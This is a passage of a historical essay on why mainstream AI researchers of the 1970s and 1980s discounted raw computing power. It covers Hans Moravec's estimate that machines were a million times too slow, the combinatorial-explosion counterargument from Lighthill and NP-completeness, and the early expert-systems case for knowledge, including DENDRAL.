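# Why the knowledge-based AI mainstream of the 1970s and 1980s discounted raw computing power

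## The computers of AI laboratories and Moravec's claim that they were too slow

By the 1970s, leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) broadly agreed on what was holding the field back: programs contained too little knowledge about the world, nobody had found a satisfactory way to write that knowledge down, and the field was short of basic ideas. They thought faster computers would be welcome but would not change much. A few people disagreed, and the most persistent was Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford University who worked on computer vision. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) calculated that the machines in AI laboratories were about a million times too slow to do what a human brain does. Why did most of the field discount this possibility, and was that reasonable on the evidence available by 1988, when Moravec restated his case in the book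 *Mind Children*?

The AI mainstream was small and centred on three universities: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Marvin Minsky was the dominant figure; Stanford, where John McCarthy ran the AI laboratory and supervised Moravec's doctorate; and Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked. A few contract research organisations worked alongside them, including the Stanford Research Institute and the Boston firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). Much of their money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a branch of the US Department of Defense. During the 1970s the builders of expert systems, led by Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford, became prominent in the field, and in the 1980s they took its methods into industry.

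### Search, heuristics and expert systems

Early AI programs solved problems by *search*. A chess program, for example, generates the legal moves in the current position, the possible replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, and looks through the growing tree for a line of play that ends well. A program can prove a theorem the same way, with steps of inference as the moves, or plan a robot's route. It may examine very many possibilities with little guidance, which researchers call *brute force*. Or it may use a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that reduces the possibilities to examine, such as ignoring any chess move that gives away the queen for nothing. Heuristics can be wrong, since giving away the queen occasionally wins, but with a good one the program does far less work.

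An *expert system* takes this idea much further. Its builders interview a specialist, such as a physician who treats infections, and write down what the specialist knows as facts and rules. A rule might be that if a patient has certain findings, the program should suspect a particular organism. A separate part of the program, the *inference engine*, applies the rules to each case. *Knowledge representation* is the problem of storing facts and know-how so that a program can use them. Many researchers of the period regarded it as the central problem of AI.

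Heuristics and rules both reduce the computation a program needs. A physician who knows which disease to suspect does not have to consider every disease, and neither does a program with the same knowledge. Researchers who worked on finding such shortcuts had an obvious reason to regard machine speed as secondary.

### The shared PDP-10

Most American AI laboratories used a PDP-10, a mainframe from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). AI researchers had helped to shape it. In *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10*, the makers' own history, Bell, Kotok and colleagues (1978) recall that McCarthy and Minsky advised on the PDP-6, the PDP-10's predecessor. The engineers wanted the PDP-6 to run Lisp, the usual language of AI programs, efficiently. They also built it for *time-sharing*, in which one computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have a large machine to himself.

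Engineers of the time quoted speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers. The measure is rough, because an instruction on one machine may accomplish more than an instruction on another. For the successive models of the line, Bell and colleagues give these figures:

| Model | First shipped | Average speed (MIPS) | Price of processor |
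|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-6 | 1964 | 0.25 | $120,000 |
| KA10 | 1967 | 0.38 | $150,000 |
| KI10 | 1972 | 0.72 | $200,000 |
| KL10 | 1975 | 1.8 | $250,000 |

A new KA10 processor with memory and other equipment cost about half a million dollars, according to Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). The system's full memory held about 9.4 million bits, a little over one megabyte. The largest scientific computers of the time ran about a hundred times faster and sold for around $10 million.

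No user had even this much computing power to himself, because the machines were shared. *TENEX Load Averages for July 1973*, a memorandum to users of ARPA's computer network, gives measurements from two shared PDP-10s, one at BBN and one at the University of Southern California. At BBN the average load climbed to nearly 10 in the early afternoon. A load of 10 means that one program is running while nine others wait, so each gets about a tenth of the processor, which on a KA10 is less than 0.05 MIPS. These two machines served users all over the network and may have been busier than a laboratory's private one, but AI projects also had overloaded computers. Staff of SUMEX-AIM, the shared computer at Stanford on which medical AI projects ran, wrote in an annual report that new work had pushed the load "beyond productive limits, particularly during prime time". SAIL's *Take Me, I'm Yours* (1991),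 a joke autobiography that the staff of Stanford's AI laboratory sent out in their old computer's name, describes an earlier case. At an open house in 1966, the computer was to pour punch for the guests with a robot arm. The staff had rehearsed the night before with nobody else on the machine, but during the open house other users' programs upset the arm's timing, and it tipped the punch over itself.

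Laboratories put up with this chiefly because of money. *C.ai*, a design study that Bell, Freeman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon completed in 1971, listed price first among the reasons for the PDP-10's popularity in ARPA-supported AI research, calling it "the only computer that the group can afford". The study, to which Newell contributed, also proposed a new AI computer with at least a hundred times the power of a PDP-10, in which ten or more fast processors would share one very large memory. The contributors presented the draft to representatives of ARPA, MIT, Stanford and the main contract laboratories. Leading researchers therefore did want faster machines, and some worked hard to get them, but most denied that slow machines were the main reason for AI's slow progress. A machine with a hundred times the power of a PDP-10 would also have fallen short, by a factor of ten thousand, of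 the figure that Moravec arrived at five years later.

### The plateau at 1 MIPS

According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s. Computing became rapidly cheaper during this period, but the money spent on each machine fell just as fast. In the mid-1960s, when American defence money was plentiful after the launch of Sputnik, AI researchers used computers that cost $10 million. They worked on million-dollar machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. In *The big freeze* (1998), the caption to a chart of these figures, Moravec wrote that the machines became cheaper and more numerous as funding shrank, which absorbed the gains in efficiency from 1960 to 1990. Computer chess was the conspicuous exception, because its prestige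 attracted large computer companies and designers of special machines.

Moravec is the main source for this plateau and used it to support an argument, so the makers' figures are a useful check. They agree with his account to within an order of magnitude. Every PDP-10 model ran within a factor of three of 1 MIPS, but speed still rose substantially, with the KL10 of 1975 nearly five times as fast as the KA10 of 1967. The fall in prices is also well documented. DEC kept the price of the PDP-10 line roughly constant and raised its speed, but Bell and his colleagues at DEC estimated that by 1975 the company could have built a processor equal to the PDP-6 to sell for $10,000, a twelfth of the original price.

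The evidence for a plateau concerns the typical AI researcher's computer. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether progress depended on that computer or on the best one that any AI researcher could use, and he suspected that some had used much faster machines before 1990. Moravec replied that the few supercomputers in existence went mostly to nuclear weapons designers and the National Security Agency's code-breakers, and that AI never had the money for one. He added that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need one, but he considered this a minor cause.

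### The case for raw power

Moravec came to his view while working on computer vision. In the early 1970s he was programming the PDP-10 to judge depth from pairs of images, as two eyes do. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls that the machine was plainly far too slow to do even that in real time. If it was too slow for one basic function of the nervous system, it had to be even further from matching the whole. He first wrote up the argument in 1974, and the fullest early version is the essay of May 1976.

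Moravec begins by observing that intelligence has evolved more than once. Octopuses and humans descend from a common ancestor that resembled a hydra and had only a primitive net of nerves, yet an octopus has been filmed working out how to pull the cork from a glass bowl and eat the lobster inside. Crows and ravens evolved a high level of intelligence separately, using parts of the brain that mammals lack. Evolution works blindly, by trying variations and keeping what survives, so Moravec argues that if it has produced intelligence several times, intelligence cannot be very hard to build.

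Moravec compared AI research to early attempts at flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that flight was possible, but the first aircraft builders lacked an engine with enough power for its weight. Samuel Langley's work on steam-powered aircraft showed how hard flight was without one, whereas with enough power, Moravec said, even a shingle will fly. Once crude aeroplanes were in the air, engineers could study lift and turbulence by experiment, and within a few decades their aircraft had surpassed the birds. An inventor who insisted on deriving the ideal wing from first principles before leaving the ground would have taken far longer. Moravec thought that AI researchers were doing this. Because their machines were too slow to run simple methods that needed a lot of computation, they spent years looking for methods that needed less, in some cases with no evidence that such methods existed.

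Moravec expected more power to let researchers run rival schemes that then existed only on paper, compare the results, and improve the better ones. Computers would also take over more of the work of programming, for instance through compilers that turn easily written programs into efficient code, and each gain would speed up the next. He thought the early products would be clumsy but would end up as efficient as anything a theorist could design, and sooner.

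Moravec took his example from his own research, a program he was writing to drive a vehicle through obstacles using a television camera. In 1978 he wrote that the program computed little more than it needed to follow objects from one image to the next, yet still took several minutes per image. Testing whether a change had improved it meant processing tens of images, which took hours. Some promising changes were very easy to program, such as taking pictures more often than every two feet of travel, which would almost certainly have helped. But changes of this kind slowed the program by a further factor of 10 or 100, so a single trial would have taken days or weeks, and he could not reasonably try them.

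### How Moravec arrived at a factor of a million

The estimate compares the nervous system and the PDP-10 on the same job. Physiologists had studied the layers of neurons nearest the retina in some detail. These layers perform simple local operations over the whole image, such as detecting edges or motion. Moravec took one such operation as his unit and asked how many the human visual system performs.

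The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the image as having a million points, or pixels. The part of the brain's cortex that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one operation. If the cortex works as hard as the retina, it therefore applies about a thousand operations to each image. The eye takes in about ten images a second. The visual system thus performs

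1,000 operations × 10 images per second = 10,000 million-pixel operations per second.

For the computer he chose a comparable operation, subtracting from each pixel the average brightness of its surroundings. On a KA10, in carefully hand-written machine code and with nobody else using the machine, this took at least 10 seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Such a picture is about a sixteenth of a million pixels, so a full image would take 160 seconds. The ratio follows:

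10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1,600,000.

Moravec then reduced his estimate by a factor of ten, because a general-purpose computer can choose which parts of the picture to work on, while the layers of the visual system process everything. He rounded the result down, which left the visual system equal to about 100,000 PDP-10s. The gap was wider for an ordinary AI project than in this calculation. AI researchers valued interpreted Lisp because programs were quick to write in it, but those programs ran 10 to 100 times slower than hand-written machine code, and time-sharing slowed each user's work by about another factor of ten.

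A second calculation covers the whole brain. Moravec defined the "compute power" of a device by the number of different states, *N*, that it can move to in one step, and the time *t* that the step takes. In the simplest case, where all the states are equally likely,

compute power = log₂ *N* / *t*, in bits per second.

Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond. That gives 2 to the power of 40 billion possible next states, and a compute power of 40 trillion bits per second. In one microsecond a PDP-10 can execute one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, which gives 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Moravec reduced this to 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. The brain's compute power is then between one and five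 million times the computer's, depending on which PDP-10 figure is used, and Moravec put the ratio at about a million.

The two calculations agree, but the first, based on vision, is more reliable because it compares the time that two systems need for the same work. The second rates the brain by the switching of its parts and the computer by its instructions, which, as Moravec himself pointed out, use the computer's parts inefficiently. A processor with 100,000 switching devices, each able to change in a ten-millionth of a second, could handle a trillion bits per second if someone rewired it for each task. It would then be only 40 times slower than the brain. Much of the millionfold gap in the second calculation therefore comes from using a computer that can be reprogrammed without rewiring.

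The weak point in Moravec's estimate is the step from the retina to the cortex, because nobody knew whether the deeper layers compute as densely as the retina does. Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the 1998 exchange with Hanson, made this objection to a later version of the estimate, noting that the retina is unusually regular and highly optimised tissue. Moravec replied that the error could run in either direction. He recalls putting the brain at about a trillion operations per second in the 1970s, 10 trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. These figures, which rose a hundredfold in twenty years, were not measurements. But even if the original estimate had been a hundred times too high, the PDP-10 would still have been ten thousand times too slow, and the size of this margin gives the argument its force.

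### Closing the gap in a decade

Moravec thought the missing factor of a million in computing power would become affordable within ten years. The price of an electronic component, allowing for gains in speed and reliability, had fallen tenfold every five years since the early 1950s. He estimated that a bulk buyer in 1976 could get a small DEC computer with added memory, somewhat less powerful than a KA10, for about $1,000. A million of them, enough for human equivalence, would cost a billion dollars. He expected the new mass market for microprocessors to cut the cost of computing by a factor of 100 in five years, and the usual trend to cut it by another factor of 10 in the next five, so that the same power would cost a million dollars by 1986. Without the unusually fast fall in the first five years, the cost in 1986 would have been $10 million, which was still only the price of a large scientific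 computer in the 1970s.

Many small computers are of little use unless they can work on one problem together, and much of the essay describes a design for connecting them. All the processors send messages at the same moment, each labelled with a destination and a priority. The messages enter a *sorting network*, a fixed arrangement of simple elements that each compare two numbers and put them in order. It sorts the messages by destination and then by priority. Further circuits pick out the most urgent message for each processor, and a second sorting network delivers it and signals to the senders whether their messages got through. The design extends one by the engineer K. E. Batcher, and the switching circuitry needed per processor grows slowly as processors are added. Moravec calculated about four chips per processor for a system of a thousand processors and about thirteen for a million,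 with delivery in a few microseconds. He also sketched a form of Lisp in which different processors work out the parts of an expression at the same time. He admitted that the software was half-baked, and thought that only experience with a working machine would improve it.

In 2004 Moravec recalled having imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, which would take about ten years and cost a few billion dollars. He had pictured researchers developing the methods on the computer as it grew. By the end of the 1970s it was clear to him that no such project would happen.

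### Moravec's four explanations for the neglect

In the last pages of the essay, under the heading "Bombast", Moravec discusses why so few people talked about the shortage of computing power if it was so obvious. He says many of the pioneers had suspected that their machines were much too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and the steady improvement of computers would soon make up the difference. Computers improved tenfold every five years, but the results in AI remained meagre.

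By then, according to Moravec, researchers had stopped mentioning the shortage of computing power. He attributed their silence partly to wishful thinking and partly to a feeling that nothing could be done about the shortage. He said they also feared for their funding, since sponsors who heard that the machines were hopelessly inadequate might decide that AI was impractical.

Moravec's last explanation is "scientific snobbery". Many of the most influential people in AI wanted their subject to resemble theoretical physics. They looked for the laws of intelligence and assumed that building an intelligent machine would be trivial once they found them. They disdained anyone who suggested that the problems were ones of engineering and scale, to be solved by many small improvements and an occasional insight. Moravec asked where space travel would be if Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked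 for the universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets.

### Three separate claims

Moravec's raw power argument is that AI was limited mainly by too little computing speed and memory. He presents this as a single argument, but it contains three claims that can each be true or false independently.

The *sufficiency claim* is that enough computing power, used with known methods, would produce human-level intelligence. Moravec comes closest to it when he writes that there are "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only the machinery makes them impractical. McCarthy called that statement "simply false" in his *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976). Elsewhere, Moravec's essay can be read as making a weaker claim, that power and known methods are enough to begin with and that using them will produce the remaining ideas.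 He notes that the aeroplane builders went on to learn aerodynamics, and he meant his proposed experiments to turn up new methods, some of them revolutionary.

The *necessity claim* is that human-level intelligence is out of reach on machines as slow as those of the 1970s. Moravec concludes from his calculations that "a million times the power of typical existing machines is required". The calculations alone cannot establish this. They show how much work a PDP-10 would have to do to copy what neurons do, but a program might reach the same result with far less computation, as a pocket calculator does in arithmetic. The allowance of a factor of ten is Moravec's guess at how much computation cleverness could save in vision. A critic who believed that better ideas could save a factor of a million could reject the claim without disputing any figure in the estimate.

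The *bottleneck claim* is that lack of computing power was the main thing slowing research at the time. Moravec asserts it when he writes that the shortage is "distorting our work", making some problems impossibly difficult and creating others where none exist. His hours of waiting for the robot vehicle are evidence for it. The claim could be true even if known methods were quite inadequate, because researchers discover better methods by running experiments. It could also be false while the necessity claim was true, if the field lacked ideas it needed before faster machines could help.

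Moravec's claim may also hold for some branches of AI but not others. Hanson pointed out that many researchers had deliberately avoided chess, image analysis and speech because they thought those fields depended on computing speed, and had chosen problems that seemed to depend on knowledge. He asked why anyone should think they had misjudged the problems they chose. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious, and needs vast computing power as well as a vast store of knowledge. He still called computer power "the pacing factor for AI", but wrote that if a few researchers received enormously powerful machines overnight, other bottlenecks would appear. Ten people could not get through enough trial and error to build an intelligent machine, he wrote, however fast their computers were.

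## Why exponential search made faster machines seem of little help

Many AI researchers had a mathematical reason to expect little from faster machines. Most AI programs of the period searched through possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows so quickly as problems get harder that even an enormous increase in speed seems to help very little. This is the most precise argument against raw power, and both critics and defenders of AI accepted its mathematics before Moravec wrote his essay.

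### The argument in numbers

The argument rests on three premises. A program facing a hard problem has to search, because nobody knows beforehand which sequence of steps will solve it. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A faster machine only multiplies the number of sequences the program can examine in a given time.

Suppose a program has on average *b* options at each step, a number known as the *branching factor*. There are then *b*² sequences of two steps, *b*³ of three, and *b*ᵈ of *d* steps, where *d* is the depth of the search. Researchers call this growth the *combinatorial explosion*. If examining one sequence takes one step of computation, a program that can afford *N* steps can search everything to a depth of

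*d* = log *N* / log *b*.

Take a problem with ten options at each step, a computer that can examine a million sequences in the time available, and another computer a million times faster. Then add a heuristic that rules out enough options to reduce the branching factor from 10 to about 3.16, the square root of 10:

| Computer | Heuristic | Branching factor | Sequences examined | Depth reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
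| Old | No | 10 | 10⁶ | 6 |
| A million times faster | No | 10 | 10¹² | 12 |
| Old | Yes | 3.16 | 10⁶ | 12 |
| A million times faster | Yes | 3.16 | 10¹² | 24 |

On this problem the heuristic adds as many levels as the new computer, and its advantage grows with depth. A machine *k* times as fast adds log *k* / log *b* levels however deep the search already goes, while the heuristic doubles the depth on either machine. Without the heuristic, reaching depth 24 would take 10²⁴ steps, which would require a computer 10¹⁸ times as fast as the old one. Moravec estimated that computers improved tenfold every five years, which in this example would add only one level in that time.

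Some real methods were this good. Game-playing programs used *alpha-beta pruning*, which stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already considered. The program still chooses a move as good as a full search would find, and if it examines the best moves first, pruning reduces the branching factor to about its square root. Moravec hoped that a machine of the kind he proposed would jump over "tall game and proof trees in a single bound". But with ten options at each step, even a million processors would take an unguided search only six levels further.

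### Lighthill's version

In Britain the argument became widely known through Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge whom the Science Research Council had asked for an outsider's view of AI. His report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill 1972), which the council published in 1973, did lasting harm to the field's standing and funding there. It identified researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments.

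Lighthill defined the explosion a little differently, as an obstacle to building "a self-organising system on a large knowledge base". He counted the possible groupings of items in the knowledge base, which multiply as the base grows. A hundred facts form 161,700 different groups of three, and a thousand facts form about 166 million. On this definition, a program's difficulties increase with the amount of knowledge it holds, so the explosion was a problem for programs rich in knowledge as well as for programs that relied on speed. Lighthill did think, however, that detailed knowledge of a narrow subject helped.

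Lighthill's clearest case was the automatic proof of mathematical theorems. In the 1950s and early 1960s, results in mathematical logic had encouraged researchers to think that a computer could prove theorems by a general procedure. Four years before Moravec's essay, Lighthill wrote that those most involved now stressed their disappointment at the combinatorial explosion "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

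Lighthill applied the same reasoning to language. Terry Winograd at MIT had written an admired program that conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were only just sufficient for slow conversation on this tiny subject, and he predicted that the explosion would severely hinder any extension to a much wider one. He did not calculate how fast the work would grow, so his observation fits Moravec's view equally well, since the program would also barely run on a large computer if computers were far too slow.

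### Why theorem provers disappointed

Much of the early optimism about theorem proving concerned *resolution*, a method that reduces logical inference to a single rule. From "A or B" and "not A or C", the rule derives "B or C". To prove a theorem, a program adds the theorem's negation to its existing statements and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. The method was attractive because, if knowledge of the world were written as logical statements, one procedure could in principle answer any question whose answer followed from them.

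But the rule doesn't specify which statements to combine. A program with 100 statements has 4,950 pairs to try, and most of the new statements they produce are true but useless. If a tenth of the pairs yield something new, the program has 595 statements after one round and about 177,000 pairs to try in the next.

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, described his colleague Robin Popplestone's problem about a blind robot. The robot's world has two places, "here" and "there", and the robot can pick up an object, let go, or move. Everything "here" is red, and the robot must get a red object "there". A child would see that the robot should let go of anything it is holding, go "here", pick something up, and go "there". A program that works purely by logic must also be told what each action leaves unchanged, for example that letting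 go of one object does not move the others. These *frame axioms* multiply with the number of actions and properties, and Michie judged that they made automatic deduction intractable even in this toy problem.

Richer logics, which can express "all" and "some", pose a further difficulty. Stephen Cook, a mathematician at Toronto, pointed out that no computable formula can use a theorem's length alone to set an upper limit on the time a program may need to prove it. A program that has run for a week without finding a proof may be about to find one or may run for ever, and a faster computer does not remove this uncertainty.

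### What NP-completeness implied

Cook's main result concerned a simpler task. A formula of *propositional logic* joins basic statements with "and", "or" and "not". It is a *tautology* if it is true whichever of the basic statements are true. The obvious test is to try every combination of true and false. Thirty basic statements have about a billion combinations, and each further statement doubles that number, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more statements in the same time.

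In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, Cook (1971) proved that an efficient test for tautologies would yield an efficient method for every problem in a class called *NP*, though he did not settle whether such a test exists. A method counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the square or the cube. The class *P* contains the problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP contains those for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution. The computer scientist Richard Karp gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle in *P Versus NP*. Deciding whether the pieces can form a solution seems hard, but checking a finished arrangement is easy.

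The following year Karp (1972), in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, showed that if any one of many classic packing, routing, matching and sequencing problems has an efficient method, they all do. Theorists call such problems *NP-complete*. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, credits Cook and, independently, Leonid Levin with the concept, and Karp with first showing how widely it applies.

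These results greatly strengthened the premise that search grows exponentially. A quick and exact method for one of these problems would also solve hundreds of others that had defeated good mathematicians, so it became harder to suppose that someone clever would eventually find a faster replacement for each slow method. The implications for AI soon became a subject in their own right, and in 1974 Michael Rabin presented a paper titled *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence* at an international computing congress.

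The results left open the possibility that all these problems had efficient methods. Cook stated that he had no lower bound on the time needed to recognise tautologies. Most theorists believed that efficient methods did not exist, but nobody had proved this by 1988 or has done so since.

NP-completeness also concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every exact method for such a problem must be slow on some inputs, but it may be fast on nearly all the inputs that people care about. In 1971, Cook had been unable to find a series of examples on which the Davis-Putnam procedure, a standard way to test formulas, needed more than polynomial time. In his introduction to a much later reprint of his paper, Karp called the practical success of many heuristics surprising and still a mystery.

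NP-completeness limits every method. If no efficient exact method exists, neither stored expert knowledge nor a faster computer can give a program one. Both help when the program has to solve only certain kinds of cases, or when an occasional wrong answer is acceptable. The theorems of Cook and Karp are therefore a reason to give up guarantees, but not a reason to prefer knowledge to hardware.

### The reply from inside AI

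AI researchers resented Lighthill's suggestion that they had overlooked the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that the field had recognised the problem from the beginning and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He conceded only that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. Michie called the explosion the AI researcher's natural enemy and wrote that "almost his entire craft is concerned with ways of combatting it".

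The council published Lighthill's report with comments by other scientists, and Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the volume. In it Stuart Sutherland, a Sussex psychologist who defended AI, gave the formula for exponential growth and said that AI researchers had understood it for years. He called solving problems by sheer search "impossible (as well as scientifically uninteresting)". The arithmetic makes search impossible when it has to go deep enough, but calling it uninteresting expresses a judgement about what AI was for, which would have applied even to a search that worked. Moravec had this attitude in mind when he complained of scientific snobbery.

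Michie's best example of the power of an idea is a puzzle of McCarthy's. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can exactly cover the remaining 62 squares. A program that tries arrangements one by one has hopelessly many to try, and as the board grows, the search soon becomes too large for any computer. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since every domino covers one black square and one white, no arrangement can work. The proof is equally short for a board a hundred million squares wide. However, somebody has to notice the colours, and Michie acknowledged that researchers had yet to devise a program that could invent such a way of looking at a problem.

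He also gave figures for a more ordinary case, a program that interprets a drawing of solid blocks. The program must decide what each line represents, such as an outward edge, an inward edge or the border of a shadow. The figures amount to about 50 possible labels per line, or 125,000 combinations where three lines meet. Only about 70 of these are physically possible for one kind of junction, and about 500 for another. The geometry of solid objects therefore has the same effect as reducing the labels per line from 50 to about four for the first kind and eight for the second.

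The evidence from chess was more ambiguous. Lighthill thought that a chess program's skill lay in the formula it used to score positions, which human players had supplied. McCarthy answered that the first chess programmers had believed this too, until experiments showed that choosing which moves to examine mattered more. When a program blundered, it had usually failed to examine the right line of play, so McCarthy concluded that programs should choose their lines better. But a program fast enough to examine more lines would also have missed fewer of them, so his diagnosis did not show which remedy was more promising.

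### A constant factor against an exponent

By 1987 the argument had become part of the case for expert systems. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) considered the growing enthusiasm for faster and highly parallel computers a distraction. They wrote that the time a task takes often increases exponentially with its size, and that parallel hardware reduces this time only by a constant factor. Adding knowledge may slow each step, because the program has to consult that knowledge, but it may also reduce the exponent, which matters far more for large problems.

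Testing this claim requires figures for problems of several sizes, since a large saving on a single problem could be a constant factor. Michie had published some for DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of molecules. For one family, as the molecule grew by two carbon atoms at a time, the number of structures possible in principle rose from 989 to 6,045 and then 38,322. The number left after the program applied its chemical knowledge rose from 12 to 36 and then 153. Knowledge slowed the growth from about sixfold at each step to three- or fourfold, which was still rapid.

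Lenat and Feigenbaum had a separate objection to parallel machines, which was that many tasks consist of steps that depend on earlier results. A million people trying to cure cancer, for example, would not find a cure in a fifth of a second. This dependence limits what a machine like Moravec's could do with a million processors, but it is not an objection to a single processor that runs each step faster.

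They made an exception for tasks that require a fixed level of performance, such as beating all humans at chess, understanding speech in real time or tracking the space shuttle in real time. For these, they conceded, "getting a large enough constant factor speedup really could solve the problem", without any appeal to their principles about knowledge. They added that the exponential growth of search would hurt more as researchers attempted harder problems.

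The concession applies more widely than they acknowledged. Exponential growth makes faster hardware seem of little help because the problem keeps growing as the machine improves. If searching to depth 12 is enough for some purpose, the million-times-faster computer in the table can do it, and it doesn't matter that depth 30 remains out of reach. Moravec's goal of human-level intelligence was also a fixed target, since people do not search to unlimited depth or solve arbitrarily large puzzles, and a machine would not have to do so to equal them. The relevant question was how much computation human performance requires. Answering it with the exponential formula required values for *b* and *d*, which nobody had for most human abilities.

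### Good enough answers, perception and learning

The argument is also weaker where an imperfect answer will do, a point Moravec discussed in his account of evolution. Finding the best assembly of parts means examining a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of parts. A designer can instead work in stages, combining small assemblies into larger ones. The effort is then exponential only in the size of each stage and proportional to the number of stages, apart from a little extra planning. With ten options for each of 12 parts, a complete search covers 10¹² designs. Four stages of three parts each require 4 × 10³, or 4,000, plus the planning. The result will probably be larger and less efficient than the best design. Moravec thought evolution had worked this way, from molecules to cells to organs, and had produced intelligence without ever finding an optimum.

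This answers the claim that intelligence must involve hopeless searches. It does not show that speed is what matters, because dividing a problem into stages that fit together is itself the kind of idea his opponents were looking for.

Much of perception involves no exponential search. In Moravec's vision example, a picture with 16 times as many points takes 16 times as long to process, so a computer a million times faster can process a million times as much. In his report, Lighthill himself was discouraged by how much computer time a robot needed to tell everyday objects apart, a problem that faster hardware directly relieves. The exponential argument does apply at later stages of vision, when a program must choose among many possible interpretations of what it has detected, as with the labelled lines.

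Learning by searching for the best of all possible theories to explain a set of examples can take exponential work, but learning by adjusting a program a little after each example need not. Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion was why programs could learn to recognise only very small spoken vocabularies, such as the ten digits. But a program that compares a single spoken word with a stored example of each word in its vocabulary does only ten times the work when the vocabulary is ten times larger. Michie cites Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved with experience until it played far better than Samuel did, and remarks that seemingly pedestrian ways of storing and reusing earlier results could have powerful effects.

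### Consequences for the three claims

This objection weakens the sufficiency claim the most. In general theorem proving and planning, a machine a million times faster could have taken an unguided search only a few levels deeper, and there was no reason to think that human-level reasoning lay within those levels. By Moravec's own estimate, the brain is as powerful as a million PDP-10s. With ten options per step, that extra power would take an unguided search only six levels deeper, so people must rely on methods that avoid most of the search. The objection does not defeat the sufficiency claim for perception, or for tasks with a fixed and fairly shallow target.

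The argument leaves the necessity claim open. The methods people use to avoid search might themselves need a lot of computation. Speed also remains useful with a heuristic, since reaching depth 24 in the table requires both the heuristic and the faster computer. The example does show how a slow machine could match a fast one with a good enough heuristic. But the formula could not establish whether such heuristics existed for vision, language or common sense, which was an empirical question.

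How far the exponential formula supports the bottleneck claim depends on how researchers find heuristics. If they find them by thought alone, the computer's speed hardly matters. But in *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), his notes for a public debate with Lighthill, McCarthy observed that other people had made the same mistake about chess as Lighthill and that only experiment had convinced them. Experiments take computer time, and a machine ten times faster can run ten times as many of the same size, a gain that the exponential formula does not affect.

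Lenat and Feigenbaum reported some direct evidence that a lack of knowledge could limit a program more than a lack of computing power. Eurisko, a program of Lenat's that tried to discover new concepts and heuristics, ran for several thousand hours of processor time on half a dozen subjects. They had expected processor time to be its ultimate limit, but concluded that it had started with far too little general knowledge of the world. This evidence came from one project, as interpreted by two advocates of the knowledge-based approach.

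## The expert-systems argument that knowledge gives a program its power

The position that Lenat and Feigenbaum defended in 1987 had developed in Feigenbaum's group at Stanford over about twenty years. Most earlier AI researchers had looked for general methods of reasoning and tested them on games, puzzles and toy worlds. Stefik's *From Early Knowledge Systems to Distributed Intelligence* describes the knowledge-based approach as a reaction against this work and its reliance on search and clever inference. Feigenbaum was therefore arguing mainly against other researchers' reasoning methods, but his argument also counted against raw computing power, since a program that performs well because of the facts and rules it holds will mostly give the same answers sooner on a faster machine.

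### From DENDRAL to the knowledge principle

The first evidence came from DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum started in 1965 with colleagues including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. A mass spectrometer breaks a sample's molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses. DENDRAL uses these masses to work out how the atoms of the original molecule were joined. The program first uses planning rules to find patterns in the data that point to particular groups of atoms. A generator then lists every structure that contains those groups and obeys the rules of chemical bonding. If several candidates remain, the program can predict each one's spectrum and rank the candidates by how well the predictions fit the data.

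At first the program relied on a general theory of how molecules break up. In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg explained why they had moved away from it. Consulting the theory about every partly built structure took far too much computer time, so they wrote specialised rules for one chemical family after another. For amines, a family of compounds that contain nitrogen, they estimated that the specialised methods ran up to 30,000 times faster than the most general ones. At Moravec's assumed rate of improvement, tenfold every five years, hardware would have taken about 22 years to deliver the same gain.

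Proponents of the argument also cited human experts as evidence. People are the best general problem solvers known, yet their performance is weak and shallow outside their specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. If expertise came mainly from general reasoning ability, it should transfer between subjects much better than it does.

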